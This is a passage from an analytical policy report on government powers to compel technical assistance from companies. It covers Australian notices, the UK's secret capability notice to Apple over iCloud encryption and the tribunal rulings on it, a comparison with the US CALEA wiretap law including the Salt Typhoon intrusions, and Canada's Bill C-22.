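The federal police's two assistance notices offer some support for the first reading, since they show companies that the police are willing to compel help. But the federal police made no formal requests in the same year. They may have asked informally and been refused, or gone straight to a notice because the company preferred an order, which is easier to defend to customers than voluntary help. An assistance notice also can't require a company to build anything, so these two provide little evidence about the threat of a capability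 notice.

The uneven use of requests weakly supports the second reading. Every police force can ask the Attorney-General for a capability notice, so every force's requests carry the same threat. If that threat produced valuable help that forces couldn't get otherwise, Victoria and Queensland would have good reason to use requests as New South Wales does.

ASIO's public statements also cast doubt on the idea that the threat of a notice is effective. In April 2024, in a speech at the National Press Club, Burgess asked technology companies to do more to give investigators access to encrypted messages under existing law. He would have had less need to appeal in public if companies were already giving way in private. But the appeal doesn't show that compulsion is unnecessary, because the Act forbids notices that require a new decryption capability, and Burgess may have wanted something that a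 capability notice could not deliver. This suggests a third explanation for the zeros, which is that the power is too narrow for the cases where agencies most want it.

The monitor proposed in 2020 that voluntary requests should not need independent approval. The case for this exemption is weaker if companies agree to requests mainly because they fear a notice, since the requests are then partly compulsory.

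Industry research has so far done little to explain why companies agree to help police. A study that the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, commissioned in 2021 is useful evidence of the Act's economic effects, including lost trust and lost business, but not of companies' reasons for agreeing.

The best available test would compare how often companies agree to requests from police and from the Signals Directorate and the Secret Intelligence Service, two agencies that can make requests but can't give either kind of notice or ask the Attorney-General for one. If companies agreed to nine in ten requests from both police and these agencies, the threat of a notice would seem to add little. If they agreed to nine in ten police requests but only five in ten from the two agencies, the first reading would look much stronger. The comparison would be imperfect because foreign intelligence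 work may call for more difficult help than a murder investigation, but the watchdogs could allow for that by comparing similar requests.

Two simpler figures would also help. The first is the number of consultation notices the Attorney-General has sent to companies. If there were several each year and the companies then agreed to help voluntarily, the power would be influencing companies before any capability notice was issued. If there were none, companies could still be responding to an unspoken threat, but the government would have much less evidence of it. The second is the share of requests that asked a company to build something new. Only a capability notice can compel such work, so if the police almost never ask for it, they have little use for the power, even as a threat.

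The police figures alone slightly favour the second reading. But they don't cover ASIO, whose use of the powers remains secret, and two years without a capability notice can't show that the police will never need one.

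## The Apple notice: what happened when a company resisted

Technical capability notices are secret in Britain, but the existence of one has become public. In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers, confirmed that the Home Secretary had given a notice to Apple. By then Apple had withdrawn an encryption feature from British customers and brought two legal claims, and the US government had pressed Britain to back down. No court has yet decided whether the notice is lawful.

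### How Advanced Data Protection works

The dispute concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service, which holds customers' photos, files and phone backups. Apple encrypts this material but by default keeps the keys in its own data centres, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). If police have a warrant for a customer's photos, Apple can decrypt them and hand them over.

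Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that has the customer's own devices generate and store the encryption keys. Apple never has these keys, so it can't read the protected material even when it receives a lawful demand (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The setting covers backups, stored files, photos and notes, but Apple still holds the keys to email, contacts and calendars.

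In return, customers will lose their data if they lose their devices, passcode and recovery method. Apple can't recover the data for them, so they must set up a recovery key or name a recovery contact before they turn the setting on.

The British rules on encryption leave it unclear whether a notice can cover this kind of protection. Either way, Apple has no existing tool it could adapt to produce readable data. It would have to redesign the setting so that it obtained the keys, or stop offering it.

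### A leaked notice and a withdrawn feature

On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January. The Tribunal's judges summarised the article two months later (Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). According to the newspaper, the notice required a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material. The Post's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the US government on encryption. The Times then reported that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the story.

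The Post predicted that Apple would stop offering the encrypted storage in the UK rather than break its promises to users. Apple did so on 21 February. New British customers could no longer turn the setting on, and Apple told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off to keep their accounts. By late November 2026, Apple had still not set them a deadline.

Apple said that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. It didn't say why it had withdrawn the feature, and The Record pointed out that if the reason was a notice, the law would have prohibited Apple from saying so.

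Apple withdrew the feature instead of building an access tool or openly defying the government. Martin's claim that Apple appears to have "effectively complied" is only partly convincing. The government did get new British customers onto storage that Apple can read, without Apple having to write new software. But existing users kept their encryption, and so did customers abroad, whose data the notice reportedly also covered.

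The harm fell mainly on customers. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, cites an estimate by the consumer group Which? that 39 to 40 million people in the UK use iCloud. Many may never have wanted the setting, but everyone who had not already turned it on lost the choice. British authorities obtained only about 3,000 targeted interception warrants in 2024, so a capability used in relatively few investigations can determine what security a company offers to tens of millions of people.

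Apple could also withdraw the feature with fairly little harm to its business because it was optional and the rest of iCloud worked without it. A messaging company whose whole product depends on end-to-end encryption might have to leave the country. Among compute providers, the closest parallel to Apple's feature is confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's work even from the provider. A provider ordered to access that work could stop selling the service in one country, and its customers there would lose protection against thieves as well as the government.

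### The first ruling against secrecy

Apple brought its first claim in early 2025. The government asked the Tribunal to keep even the existence of the claim secret, and on 5 March asked it to leave the hearing off the public list. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, calling a hearing in total secrecy "a truly extraordinary step". The Tribunal published the date, the case number and the judges' names on its website, but not the parties.

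On 13 March, the day before the hearing, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals filed a separate complaint. It challenged the lawfulness and secrecy of the whole notice system, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The BBC and nine other media organisations also submitted arguments for openness. The hearing still took place in private, because a public hearing would have revealed what the government wanted to keep secret before the judges had ruled on whether it should stay secret.

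On 7 April Singh and Johnson rejected the government's application. They accepted that the law required them to give considerable weight to the Home Secretary's view of national security. They could depart from it only if it was irrational or contained some other legal error, such as a serious flaw in its logic. They concluded that publishing the "bare details" of the case would not cause the damage the government claimed, but gave their reasons in a private judgment. Outsiders therefore do not know why the argument failed under a test that strongly favours the government.

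The ruling officially confirmed that Apple was suing the Home Secretary and that the case concerned technical capability notices, but it did not confirm that Apple had received one. The judges warned readers not to treat the judgment as a sign that the press reports were accurate or inaccurate.

In July 2025 the Tribunal told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, a method the Tribunal had used after the Snowden leaks. The judges planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026. They refused a request to take part from WhatsApp, which the result might affect because it encrypts its users' messages end to end. The rules on consultation before a notice leave out such companies too. The campaign groups could still make the general case against the power.

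### Pressure from Washington

The US government objected within weeks of the leak. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that she had "grave concern" about any foreign country requiring Apple to create a backdoor into Americans' data. Two days later President Trump met the British Prime Minister and afterwards told The Spectator that the demand was "something, you know, that you hear about with China".

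Members of Congress had less success getting information. Apple and Google told them neither company could say whether it had received a notice, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. Five members, including Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson, asked the Tribunal in March 2025 for permission to discuss the reported notice with Congress. The judges replied that they had no power to grant it. By June, some US politicians wanted to rewrite the CLOUD Act, the US law that allows Britain to request data directly from American companies.

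On 20 July the Financial Times quoted an official in Britain's technology department as saying the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor into the encrypted data of American citizens.

Gabbard's announcement is good evidence that the two governments had reached some understanding, but weaker evidence of its terms. She had reason to present the result as a victory, and the UK did not confirm that it had made any demand. She also promised nothing to people who weren't American.

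### Assumed facts about a worldwide order

Eight days after Gabbard's post, the Tribunal issued a decision that set out the assumed facts. Under those facts, the notice required Apple to provide and maintain a capability to disclose certain categories of data from its cloud backup service, and to remove electronic protection where practicable. These duties applied to iCloud users worldwide and covered ordinary iCloud storage as well as data under Advanced Data Protection.

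Computer Weekly took this as a sign that Britain had not yet dropped its demand for Americans' data. The document is weak evidence of that, because the assumptions may have described the January notice as it stood when Apple sued. They are better evidence of what the original notice contained, although the judges accepted them without finding that they were true. Bernard Keenan, a specialist in surveillance law at University College London, told Computer Weekly that the assumptions made the notice's terms "pretty easy to infer".

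Apple argued that the notice prevented it from offering Advanced Data Protection anywhere in the world. If that was true, a British minister had limited the security Apple could offer customers outside the UK. Withdrawing the feature only in the UK could not satisfy such an order, so Apple would have had to withdraw it everywhere, find another way to comply, or challenge the order.

### A narrower order and a second claim

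On 1 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for access to British users' data only. It also quoted two senior British government figures as saying the US was no longer pressing the UK to rescind the order.

It is unclear who counts as British for this purpose. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* refers to both British users and British citizens. An order based on location might cover an American living in London, while one based on citizenship might cover a Briton living in New York. The article notes that Apple might not be able to tell such people apart.

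Caroline Wilson Palow, Privacy International's legal director, said the narrower order was progress but might threaten security worldwide as much as the first. Her warning would be strongest if Apple had to build a new way to obtain keys, because attackers might learn to use it on accounts in other countries. It would be much weaker if Apple complied by continuing to withhold the feature from British customers, since that requires no new access tool.

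If these reports are right, American pressure led to a change that the formal British safeguards had not produced. A Judicial Commissioner must approve every notice, so a British judge must have accepted the January order as necessary and proportionate. The reported change came only after the US government objected, and it matched what the US government had asked for. At the February 2025 meeting, Vice President Vance, speaking about free speech, had said that what the British did in their own country was up to them, but complained about effects on American companies and citizens.

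A foreign government is an unreliable check on a notice. It protects its own citizens first, and here British customers remained under the restriction after the Americans had reportedly secured their exemption. It also has to learn that the notice exists, and in this case it learned through a leak. Larkmail, the invented British email company from the earlier example, would have no foreign government to object on its behalf. The largest compute providers are American, so a British notice to one of them could lead to a similar dispute, but a smaller British provider would have to rely on the Commissioner, the review procedure and the Tribunal.

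The Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after what the judges later called a "change of circumstances", which they did not explain. Privacy International dates the dismissal to shortly after the October report, and Keenan and Basri infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or substantially modified it, under American pressure. That is the most likely explanation, and it would mean that a minister can end a case by replacing the order under challenge. The planned hearing in early 2026 never tested whether Apple's original notice was lawful.

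The campaign groups' case continued because it challenged the power in general. The Tribunal refused to tell them the terms of any revised notice because neither Apple nor the Home Office had publicly confirmed that one existed (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). The groups filed an amended complaint in February 2026, with a full hearing due that December. After Apple brought its second claim in July 2026, the parties agreed that a December hearing was no longer practical.

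### What the government argued in 2026

The new claim reopened the argument about secrecy. On 17 September 2026 three judges, Lady Carmichael, Mr Justice Chamberlain and Mr Justice Johnson, considered whether they could say in public that Apple had a notice. Everyone could attend the first of three sessions, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third. Jason Beer, a barrister instructed by the Tribunal, put arguments for whoever was absent. The judges later issued a separate judgment for each session and published only the first (UKIPTrib 9 of 2026).

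The government relied on its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a notice existed, and said that even a bare confirmation would damage national security. Its evidence included a witness statement from the head of the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit that it had already used in 2025. According to its witness evidence, ministers and officials had consistently kept to the policy, and the Home Office had investigated the newspaper reports that cited government sources but had identified no such source.

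The Tribunal's rules gave the government a strong position if the judges accepted this evidence. Rule 7 forbids the Tribunal from disclosing information in a way that would prejudice national security. Administrative Court Blog explains that the Tribunal treats the rule as an absolute prohibition, so the judges could not accept some damage to national security for the sake of open justice. Apple and the campaign groups had to persuade them that confirmation would cause no such damage.

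The judges repeated that courts should usually accept the government's assessment of a security risk. But they relied on a 2025 High Court decision, in a case involving the BBC, which held that this deference depends on confidence in how officials prepared the assessment. The decision also requires a party relying on the policy to tell the court about any arguable departure from it, and whether anyone authorised the departure. Keenan and Basri link this stricter approach to the discovery in that case that MI5 had given a court false evidence.

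### Why the judges rejected the argument

The newspaper reports did the most damage to the government's case. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that officials had briefed The Times and the Financial Times about the notice, and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them to do so. The government could have countered that inference with details of its leak investigations, but it provided none.

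Nobody admitted to authorising anything, so this finding is an inference, but a reasonable one. The reports cited several government sources over eight months, and only the government could have shown what its investigators had asked and whom they had questioned.

The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior American officials, as Wyden and Davidson's 2026 letter described. The judges treated this as a further clear departure from the policy, and it does undermine the claim that the government had applied the policy consistently. But criminals learn nothing from a confidential briefing to an ally, so this is weaker evidence that confirmation would be harmless than the press briefings were.

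The judges then considered what an enemy would learn from official confirmation of the notice. They concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about it, and observed that Google's chatbot would give the answer if asked. Authorised briefings and repeated remarks by American leaders had left very little doubt that the notice existed. This weakens the argument the government could make that official confirmation removes doubts left by a newspaper report.

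The government had predicted damage if the Tribunal revealed Apple's first claim. The Tribunal revealed it in April 2025, and seventeen months later the government offered no assessment showing that damage had followed. This doesn't prove there was none, but it made a similar prediction harder to accept.

The judges therefore confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri say that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed, against the government's wishes, that a specific surveillance order existed. The ruling may not help many other companies, though, because it depends on unusually wide publicity. Larkmail could not argue that its notice was already widely known if nobody had leaked it.

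The judges also agreed with the government that publishing the whole notice and all the evidence would damage national security. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the judges will decide whether some details can become public.

### Confirmed, assumed and reported

Some accounts of the judgment go further than the judges did. Liberty announced that the government had been forced to confirm that it "ordered Apple to weaken encryption services", although Liberty's statement also says that the details of the notice remain secret. Administrative Court Blog cites the judgment to support the view that the notice appears to require Apple to maintain access to decrypted data, but in the cited passage Carmichael and colleagues were summarising media reports.

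| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice | Confirmed by the Tribunal in November 2026 |
| Apple brought claims in early 2025 and July 2026 | Confirmed by the Tribunal |
| A notice covered iCloud users worldwide | Assumed for legal argument in August 2025, and reported by the press |
| Apple received its first notice in January 2025 | Press reports |
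| The UK agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data | Public statement by Gabbard |
| A September 2025 notice covers British users only | Press reports |
| The notice requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators | Government statement in November 2026 |

The public judgment does not specify which of the two reported notices is now in force. It is probably the September one, because Apple's first claim ended after circumstances changed and the judges confirmed the notice during Apple's second claim.

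### How secrecy still limits the debate

After the judgment, a government spokesperson told The Record that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that investigators need a judge's authorisation and never have direct access to a company's systems.

"Maintain" is accurate for default iCloud accounts, where Apple already holds the keys. For accounts under Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to obtain keys that it designed the feature never to give it. The statement doesn't specify whether the notice covers those accounts. Apple knows, but it can't publish the terms without the Home Secretary's permission, so the government can summarise the notice without Apple being free to correct the summary.

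Parliament has been at a similar disadvantage. Security Minister Dan Jarvis refused to answer a question about the notice earlier in 2026, citing national security. After two years of press coverage, members still have no official account of its terms, so they could debate whether ministers should have such a power, but not whether this use of it was too broad, what it would cost, or whether officials had considered a less intrusive method.

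Some people with intelligence experience doubt that this much secrecy is useful. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ argued in 2018 that the workings of any scheme for special access to encrypted data would probably become public, but that this would not simply drive criminals to other services. Their view conflicts with the government's argument that naming companies would lead criminals to change operators. The officials were writing about access schemes in general, so their view doesn't settle whether every detail of Apple's notice should be public. It does support disclosing which kinds of data a notice covers and whether it applies abroad, since a suspect couldn't learn from either how investigators use the capability in a particular case.

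### What the Tribunal still has to decide

The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the Tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public because they concern the meaning of the Act. One of these two is whether a notice can require a capability for interception outside the UK. If Apple wins that point, ministers would need new legislation to issue another worldwide order of this kind.

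Apple's other public ground of challenge concerns whether ministers can use the power to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. This matters more for British users, because a company that must always be able to produce readable data can't give customers sole control of their keys. A duty to assist investigators therefore also limits product design. The government can reply that Parliament expressly allowed notices to require the removal of encryption. Apple can answer that this permission covers only protection it applied itself, and that Parliament did not give ministers a general power to decide which security products companies may sell.

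Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. Computer Weekly points to a precedent involving the messaging service Telegram, where the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand for decryption. That ruling helps Apple if the British notice would weaken security for everyone. The government is likely to stress that investigators need a separate warrant for each target or operation, and that a judge approved the notice. Those safeguards don't protect customers from an intruder, so the decision may depend on technical evidence about what Apple would have to build. The Tribunal may hear much of that evidence in private.

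The case could still end without an answer. A UK notice lasts two years unless the Home Secretary renews it, so one given in September 2025 would expire in September 2027, a few months after the expected hearing. The Home Secretary could also revoke or replace it sooner. If the Tribunal dismissed Apple's second claim as a result, as it did the first, only the campaign groups' challenge to the general power could still produce a ruling.

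## Targeted notices and CALEA's industry-wide duty compared

CALEA, the 1994 US law on wiretap capability, binds every telecommunications carrier in the country as soon as it starts operating. It excludes services that store customers' files, so it would have placed no duty on Apple's iCloud.

### How CALEA works

The US Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) because new telephone technology was making wiretaps harder. Its main duties took effect in October 1998 and apply to telecommunications carriers, mainly companies, including mobile networks, that carry calls or data for anyone willing to pay.

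The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, can extend CALEA to a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, if doing so is in the public interest. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), it used this power in 2005 to cover broadband companies that run their own networks, as well as internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers.

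Given a court order or other lawful authorisation, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without anybody else's;
- isolate information such as the numbers dialled, if it is reasonably available;
- deliver both in a format that the government can send on to its own premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and the secrecy of the wiretap.

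Under CALEA, an employee of the carrier must take a deliberate step to start any wiretap at its switching premises, so police can't start one by themselves. The Attorney General publishes the number of wiretaps that carriers must be able to run at once. A carrier that lacks the capacity reports the shortfall and counts as compliant until the Attorney General agrees to pay for the expansion.

CALEA also doesn't let police require a specific design or stop a carrier from introducing a new service or feature. A British minister has more power over design, since a company that asks for a review of its notice can't make changes that would reduce its ability to help the authorities.

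CALEA excludes "information services", which it defines as offering a capability for storing, processing or retrieving information via telecommunications. These include email, messaging and online storage. Renting out computing power over the internet closely fits the definition, so CALEA as written would almost certainly not bind a compute provider.

Under CALEA, a carrier has to decrypt a customer's communication only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier that doesn't hold the keys to an end-to-end encrypted message therefore has no duty to decrypt it. The British Regulations contain only the first condition, which leaves their treatment of end-to-end encryption unsettled.

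A carrier can prove it complies with CALEA by following a technical standard published by an industry association. Anyone who considers the standard deficient, including the FBI or a privacy group, can ask the FCC to set a better one. If no standard exists, the carrier can still launch its service, but it must find its own way to meet the duty. Equipment manufacturers must supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge. A similar rule could be useful for AI chips, because a compute provider can't by itself add a location check that depends on the manufacturer's hardware.

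Congress authorised $500 million over four years, mainly to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the government did not pay, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers pay to make newer equipment compliant unless the FCC finds that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". The Attorney General can then pay the extra cost, and if the Attorney General declines, the carrier counts as compliant.

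A court can order a carrier to comply only if police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable, or would have been with timely action. The court can also impose a civil penalty, which the 1994 Act capped at $10,000 for each day of violation.

### The best case for each model

CALEA's industry-wide duty lets companies plan, because they can buy equipment that meets a published standard and know that every competitor must do the same. Congress also settled the hardest questions in public, including whether a carrier must break encryption it has no key for, so no company has to negotiate them alone and in secret with officials who can issue an order if the talks fail.

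Under the notice model, companies do not have to build access tools that nobody will use. Each tool costs money and gives intruders something to attack, and many small companies will rarely or never receive a warrant. Officials can also serve notices on providers of a new kind of service without waiting for legislators or a regulator to redefine an industry.

### Coverage and movement between companies

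Under CALEA, a suspect who switches phone carriers can still be wiretapped, because both carriers can carry out a wiretap. Moving from phone calls to a messaging app helps the suspect a great deal, because CALEA doesn't cover the app. The FCC closed part of this gap in 2005, eleven years after the Act, but it could not remove the exclusion for information services.

A British minister can serve a notice on a messaging company, but suspects may then move to a similar app whose operator has not received one. Keeping notices secret reduces this movement, and officials can also try to anticipate it. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, a small but fast-growing operator may receive a data retention notice before investigators need its data. Officials could sensibly take the same approach with technical capability notices, but they would still need months to consult the company, obtain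 approval and wait for engineers to build the tool.

Both models can also lose coverage when a company withdraws a feature or leaves the country instead of complying. Apple withdrew an encryption feature from British customers, and the messaging service Signal has told Canadian legislators that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

Notices have the advantage here because they can cover more kinds of service. Developers training frontier AI are also less likely than messaging users to move to a company without a notice, because few companies can supply enough chips.

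### Cost and fairness between competitors

An industry-wide duty applies equally to all competitors, but its fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies. If a wiretap system costs $2 million, a carrier with 10 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while one with 100,000 customers pays $20. CALEA partly allows for this, because the FCC must consider a carrier's financial resources and the effect on competition when it decides whether compliance is reasonably achievable.

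Australia provides some evidence of what a general duty costs. All its telecommunications companies must be able to intercept communications on their networks, and they pay the capital and running costs. *Telcos and law enforcement* (2025), a report by the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, puts the cost to the companies surveyed at A$26.1 million in 2024–25, or about A$9,600 for each interception warrant agencies obtained that year. The true figure is probably higher, because ACMA has surveyed fewer companies about these costs since 2022–23.

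There is no comparable British figure. The government contributes to the cost of a notice, but secrecy prevents it from publishing how much each company receives. CALEA requires the Attorney General to report the payments to each carrier publicly every year, so rivals can see who has received public money.

Notices can distort competition even when the government covers the full cost of compliance. If Larkmail must keep its customers' messages readable and its rival need not, the rival can offer better privacy. An industry-wide duty is fairer between direct competitors, while notices spare small companies whose help investigators seldom need. Fairness matters more when the companies are alike. A handful of large compute providers selling similar services would have good reason to object if only one had to build an oversight feature.

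### Fit with each company's technology

A notice seems likely to fit a company's systems better, since officials must discuss feasibility with that company before issuing it. CALEA allows flexibility by specifying the result and leaving the design to the carrier. A carrier with an unusual network can build its own solution, and one with ordinary equipment can follow the industry standard. Any standard the FCC sets must meet the capability requirements cost-effectively, protect the privacy of other communications and give carriers reasonable time to adopt it.

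CALEA's duty becomes difficult to apply when technology changes so much that the required result no longer makes sense. Its drafters had telephone calls in mind, and one of its four capabilities concerns "call-identifying information", which is clear for a phone call but harder to define for a video meeting or a shared document. A minister issuing a technical capability notice can define the data afresh each time, within the limits of the Regulations.

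CALEA's method therefore suits a stable technology that many companies use in much the same way, and a notice suits an unusual or fast-changing service. CALEA's method would probably work for identity records of large compute customers. But suspending one AI workload without damaging another may depend on details of a provider's scheduling software that no general standard would capture.

### Public debate and legal certainty

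CALEA's duty is clearly easier to debate in public than a targeted notice. Anyone can read the duty, lobby Congress to change it or object to a technical standard. Customers can also learn that every American phone carrier has a wiretap capability, while a British customer normally can't find out whether an email company has one under a notice.

A published duty still leaves some legal uncertainty, because carriers and regulators can disagree about its meaning. In 2025 the FCC adopted two opposite readings of CALEA's security provision within ten months. But carriers could read both decisions, answer the arguments and plan for either result. A company that disputes the meaning of a UK notice needs permission to do any of this in public.

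### Security and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into several American communications companies. The FCC counts at least eight. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) counts at least nine and reports that the hackers also breached the systems carriers use to handle wiretap requests.

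The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have confirmed part of this. In a joint statement, they said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI (2025) repeated these findings the following April. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the information about law enforcement requests which of its agents the FBI was watching.

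The two agencies did not report that the hackers got in through wiretap equipment, or that they used it to start wiretaps of their own. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers had a broader aim, to get deep into the networks and gain wide access to Americans' information. According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had been warned four years earlier that such weaknesses had created a "perilous" situation. On this evidence, wiretap information was one of the things stolen from poorly protected networks, and nobody has publicly shown that CALEA caused the intrusions.

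The FCC responded in January 2025 with a ruling on section 105, which requires legal authority and an employee's involvement for wiretaps. It concluded that carriers must also secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone, including foreign hackers. It said carriers would be unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and fixing known flaws. These precautions had to cover the whole company, because an intruder could break into an office computer and reach the wiretap system from there.

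Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. In November 2025, under new leadership, it did so by two votes to one, according to USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). The new majority objected that section 105 covers only interceptions "within its switching premises", not the carrier's entire network, and that "interception" means obtaining a communication while it is travelling, which excludes the theft of stored data. The FCC also preferred to work with carriers voluntarily, and cited their promises to repair flaws faster and tighten access controls.

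The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later concluded that the reversal was itself a rule. The FCC should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026). GAO's finding doesn't restore the January ruling, but submitting the reversal would let Congress vote it down.

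The majority's reading fits the words of section 105 better. It also exposes a serious weakness in CALEA, which makes every carrier build a sensitive capability but, on this reading, doesn't make the carrier secure the rest of its network. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute because a carrier can drop them when budgets tighten. Congress could pass a law requiring carriers to secure their networks, but the Senate bill described in The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* in September 2026 would create only voluntary practices and optional certification.

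Tailored capabilities might have reduced the damage. Under a notice system, fewer small carriers would have had wiretap systems to attack, and hackers who learned how one carrier's tool worked might have had less use for that knowledge elsewhere. Officials can also tailor security standards and update deadlines to each company.

But officials choosing which American carriers to serve with notices would have started with the largest, and Salt Typhoon breached nearly all of those. Intruders can still reach a tailored tool if the network around it is badly maintained. The tool may even be less secure than a standard one, because secrecy prevents most independent researchers from examining it.

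Salt Typhoon is good evidence that any law requiring access should also require strong security around it, but it does little to show that notices are safer than industry-wide duties. Investigators have not published a technical account of how the hackers reached the court-ordered information, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from wiretap equipment or from an ordinary office system. There is also no public record of break-ins at companies with UK notices to compare with the American cases, and a breach of a British capability might never become public because describing it could reveal the notice.

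### Australia uses both models

Governments can use both models. Australia has a general interception duty that covers the capability investigators use most, and its notices can require other kinds of help from a much wider range of companies. The duty and the notices overlap very little because the notices can't require telecommunications companies to have interception capability.

This division may partly explain why the government has reported no capability notices in recent years. Police already have a reliable way to intercept calls and internet traffic, so they need a notice only for something unusual. A country without the general duty might have to serve a notice on every major carrier, so the Australian figures are not good evidence that a notice system on its own would need few orders.

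### Canada's combined proposal

Canada is close to adopting a system that links the two approaches more tightly. Its current rules on building capabilities come from a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice calls, according to the Government of Canada's *Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act* (2026). For other services, companies decide whether to maintain the ability to help authorities. Part 2 of Bill C-22 would replace this with general duties for "core providers" and separate orders for individual companies.

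Canada's cabinet would define classes of core provider by regulation, probably starting with telephone and satellite companies, and set duties for each class. The House of Commons of Canada's *An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), as a committee amended it in June, allows regulations on technical capabilities, access equipment and the retention of metadata (data about communications, without their content) for up to six months. A core provider that needs more time to meet a requirement can apply for a temporary exemption, and the requirement doesn't apply while the minister considers the application.

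The Minister of Public Safety could also give an order to any electronic service provider, whether or not it is a core provider. The company could respond first, and the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, would have to approve the order, which could last no more than two years. The minister could choose to pay compensation. Neither a regulation nor an order could make a company introduce a "systemic vulnerability", a limit similar to Australia's.

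The Government of Canada argues that this is better than requiring whole sectors, including small businesses, to have the same capabilities. That is a sensible reason to set different duties for different classes. However, an order can contain anything a regulation can, and it prevails if the two conflict. A minister could therefore use a confidential order to impose stricter duties on one company than the published rules do, which would weaken the legal certainty the general duties are supposed to provide.

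Encryption has been the most disputed part of Canada's Bill C-22 in the Senate. Senator Pierre Dalphond defended the bill's decryption clause as modelled on CALEA, and asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Apple or Signal than the US does. In *I Obviously Believe It Can*, the legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) points out that CALEA excludes messaging services altogether, so the Canadian bill applies CALEA's wording to companies that Congress chose not to cover. CALEA also bars police from dictating designs, whereas C-22 would let the government require a provider to install access equipment.

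Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to stop the bill from ever compelling a provider to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. Senator Tony Dean said the amendment would harm police work and was also unnecessary, because he believed the bill didn't affect end-to-end encryption. When another senator asked how it could be both, he replied, "I obviously believe it can." The Senate defeated the amendment by 49 votes to 13. Citizens could at least see how weak Dean's answer was, which they couldn't have done if officials and one company had argued the point in private talks about a notice.

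The Senate passed the bill on 3 December 2026 by 58 votes to 6 and returned it to the House of Commons with amendments, so it is not yet law. The government supported eight of the eleven amendments that a Senate committee had made. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, lists the three that passed over the objections of the bill's sponsor:

- a requirement that duties be necessary and proportionate;
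- a tighter definition of systemic vulnerability, which still excludes risks that affect only people named in a warrant;
- a new annual report on orders for subscriber information.

The Commons must now decide whether to accept the changes. The requirement of necessity and proportionality matters most for this comparison, because both the general regulations and orders for individual companies would have to meet it. Without it, the government would only have to consider factors such as cost, feasibility and privacy.

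### The three systems side by side

The Australian column covers both its notices and its general interception duty.

| | UK notice | Australia | CALEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty | Only companies that receive a notice | All telecommunications companies for interception; other companies only if served | All telecommunications carriers |
| Messaging and cloud services | A minister can serve them | The authorities can serve them | Excluded |
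| Who pays | Government makes an "appropriate contribution" | Companies pay for interception capability; government normally covers reasonable costs of a notice | Government could pay for pre-1995 equipment; carriers pay for most later equipment |
| Who chooses the design | Minister can specify steps after consulting the company | For notices, Attorney-General can specify steps after consultation | Carrier, often by following an industry standard |
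| Encryption | Company may have to remove protection it applied, if reasonably practicable | Notice can't require a new decryption capability | Carrier must decrypt only if it provided the encryption and can undo it |
| Who approves an individual order | Minister and Judicial Commissioner | Two ministers for a capability notice | No order needed; the duty is in the Act |
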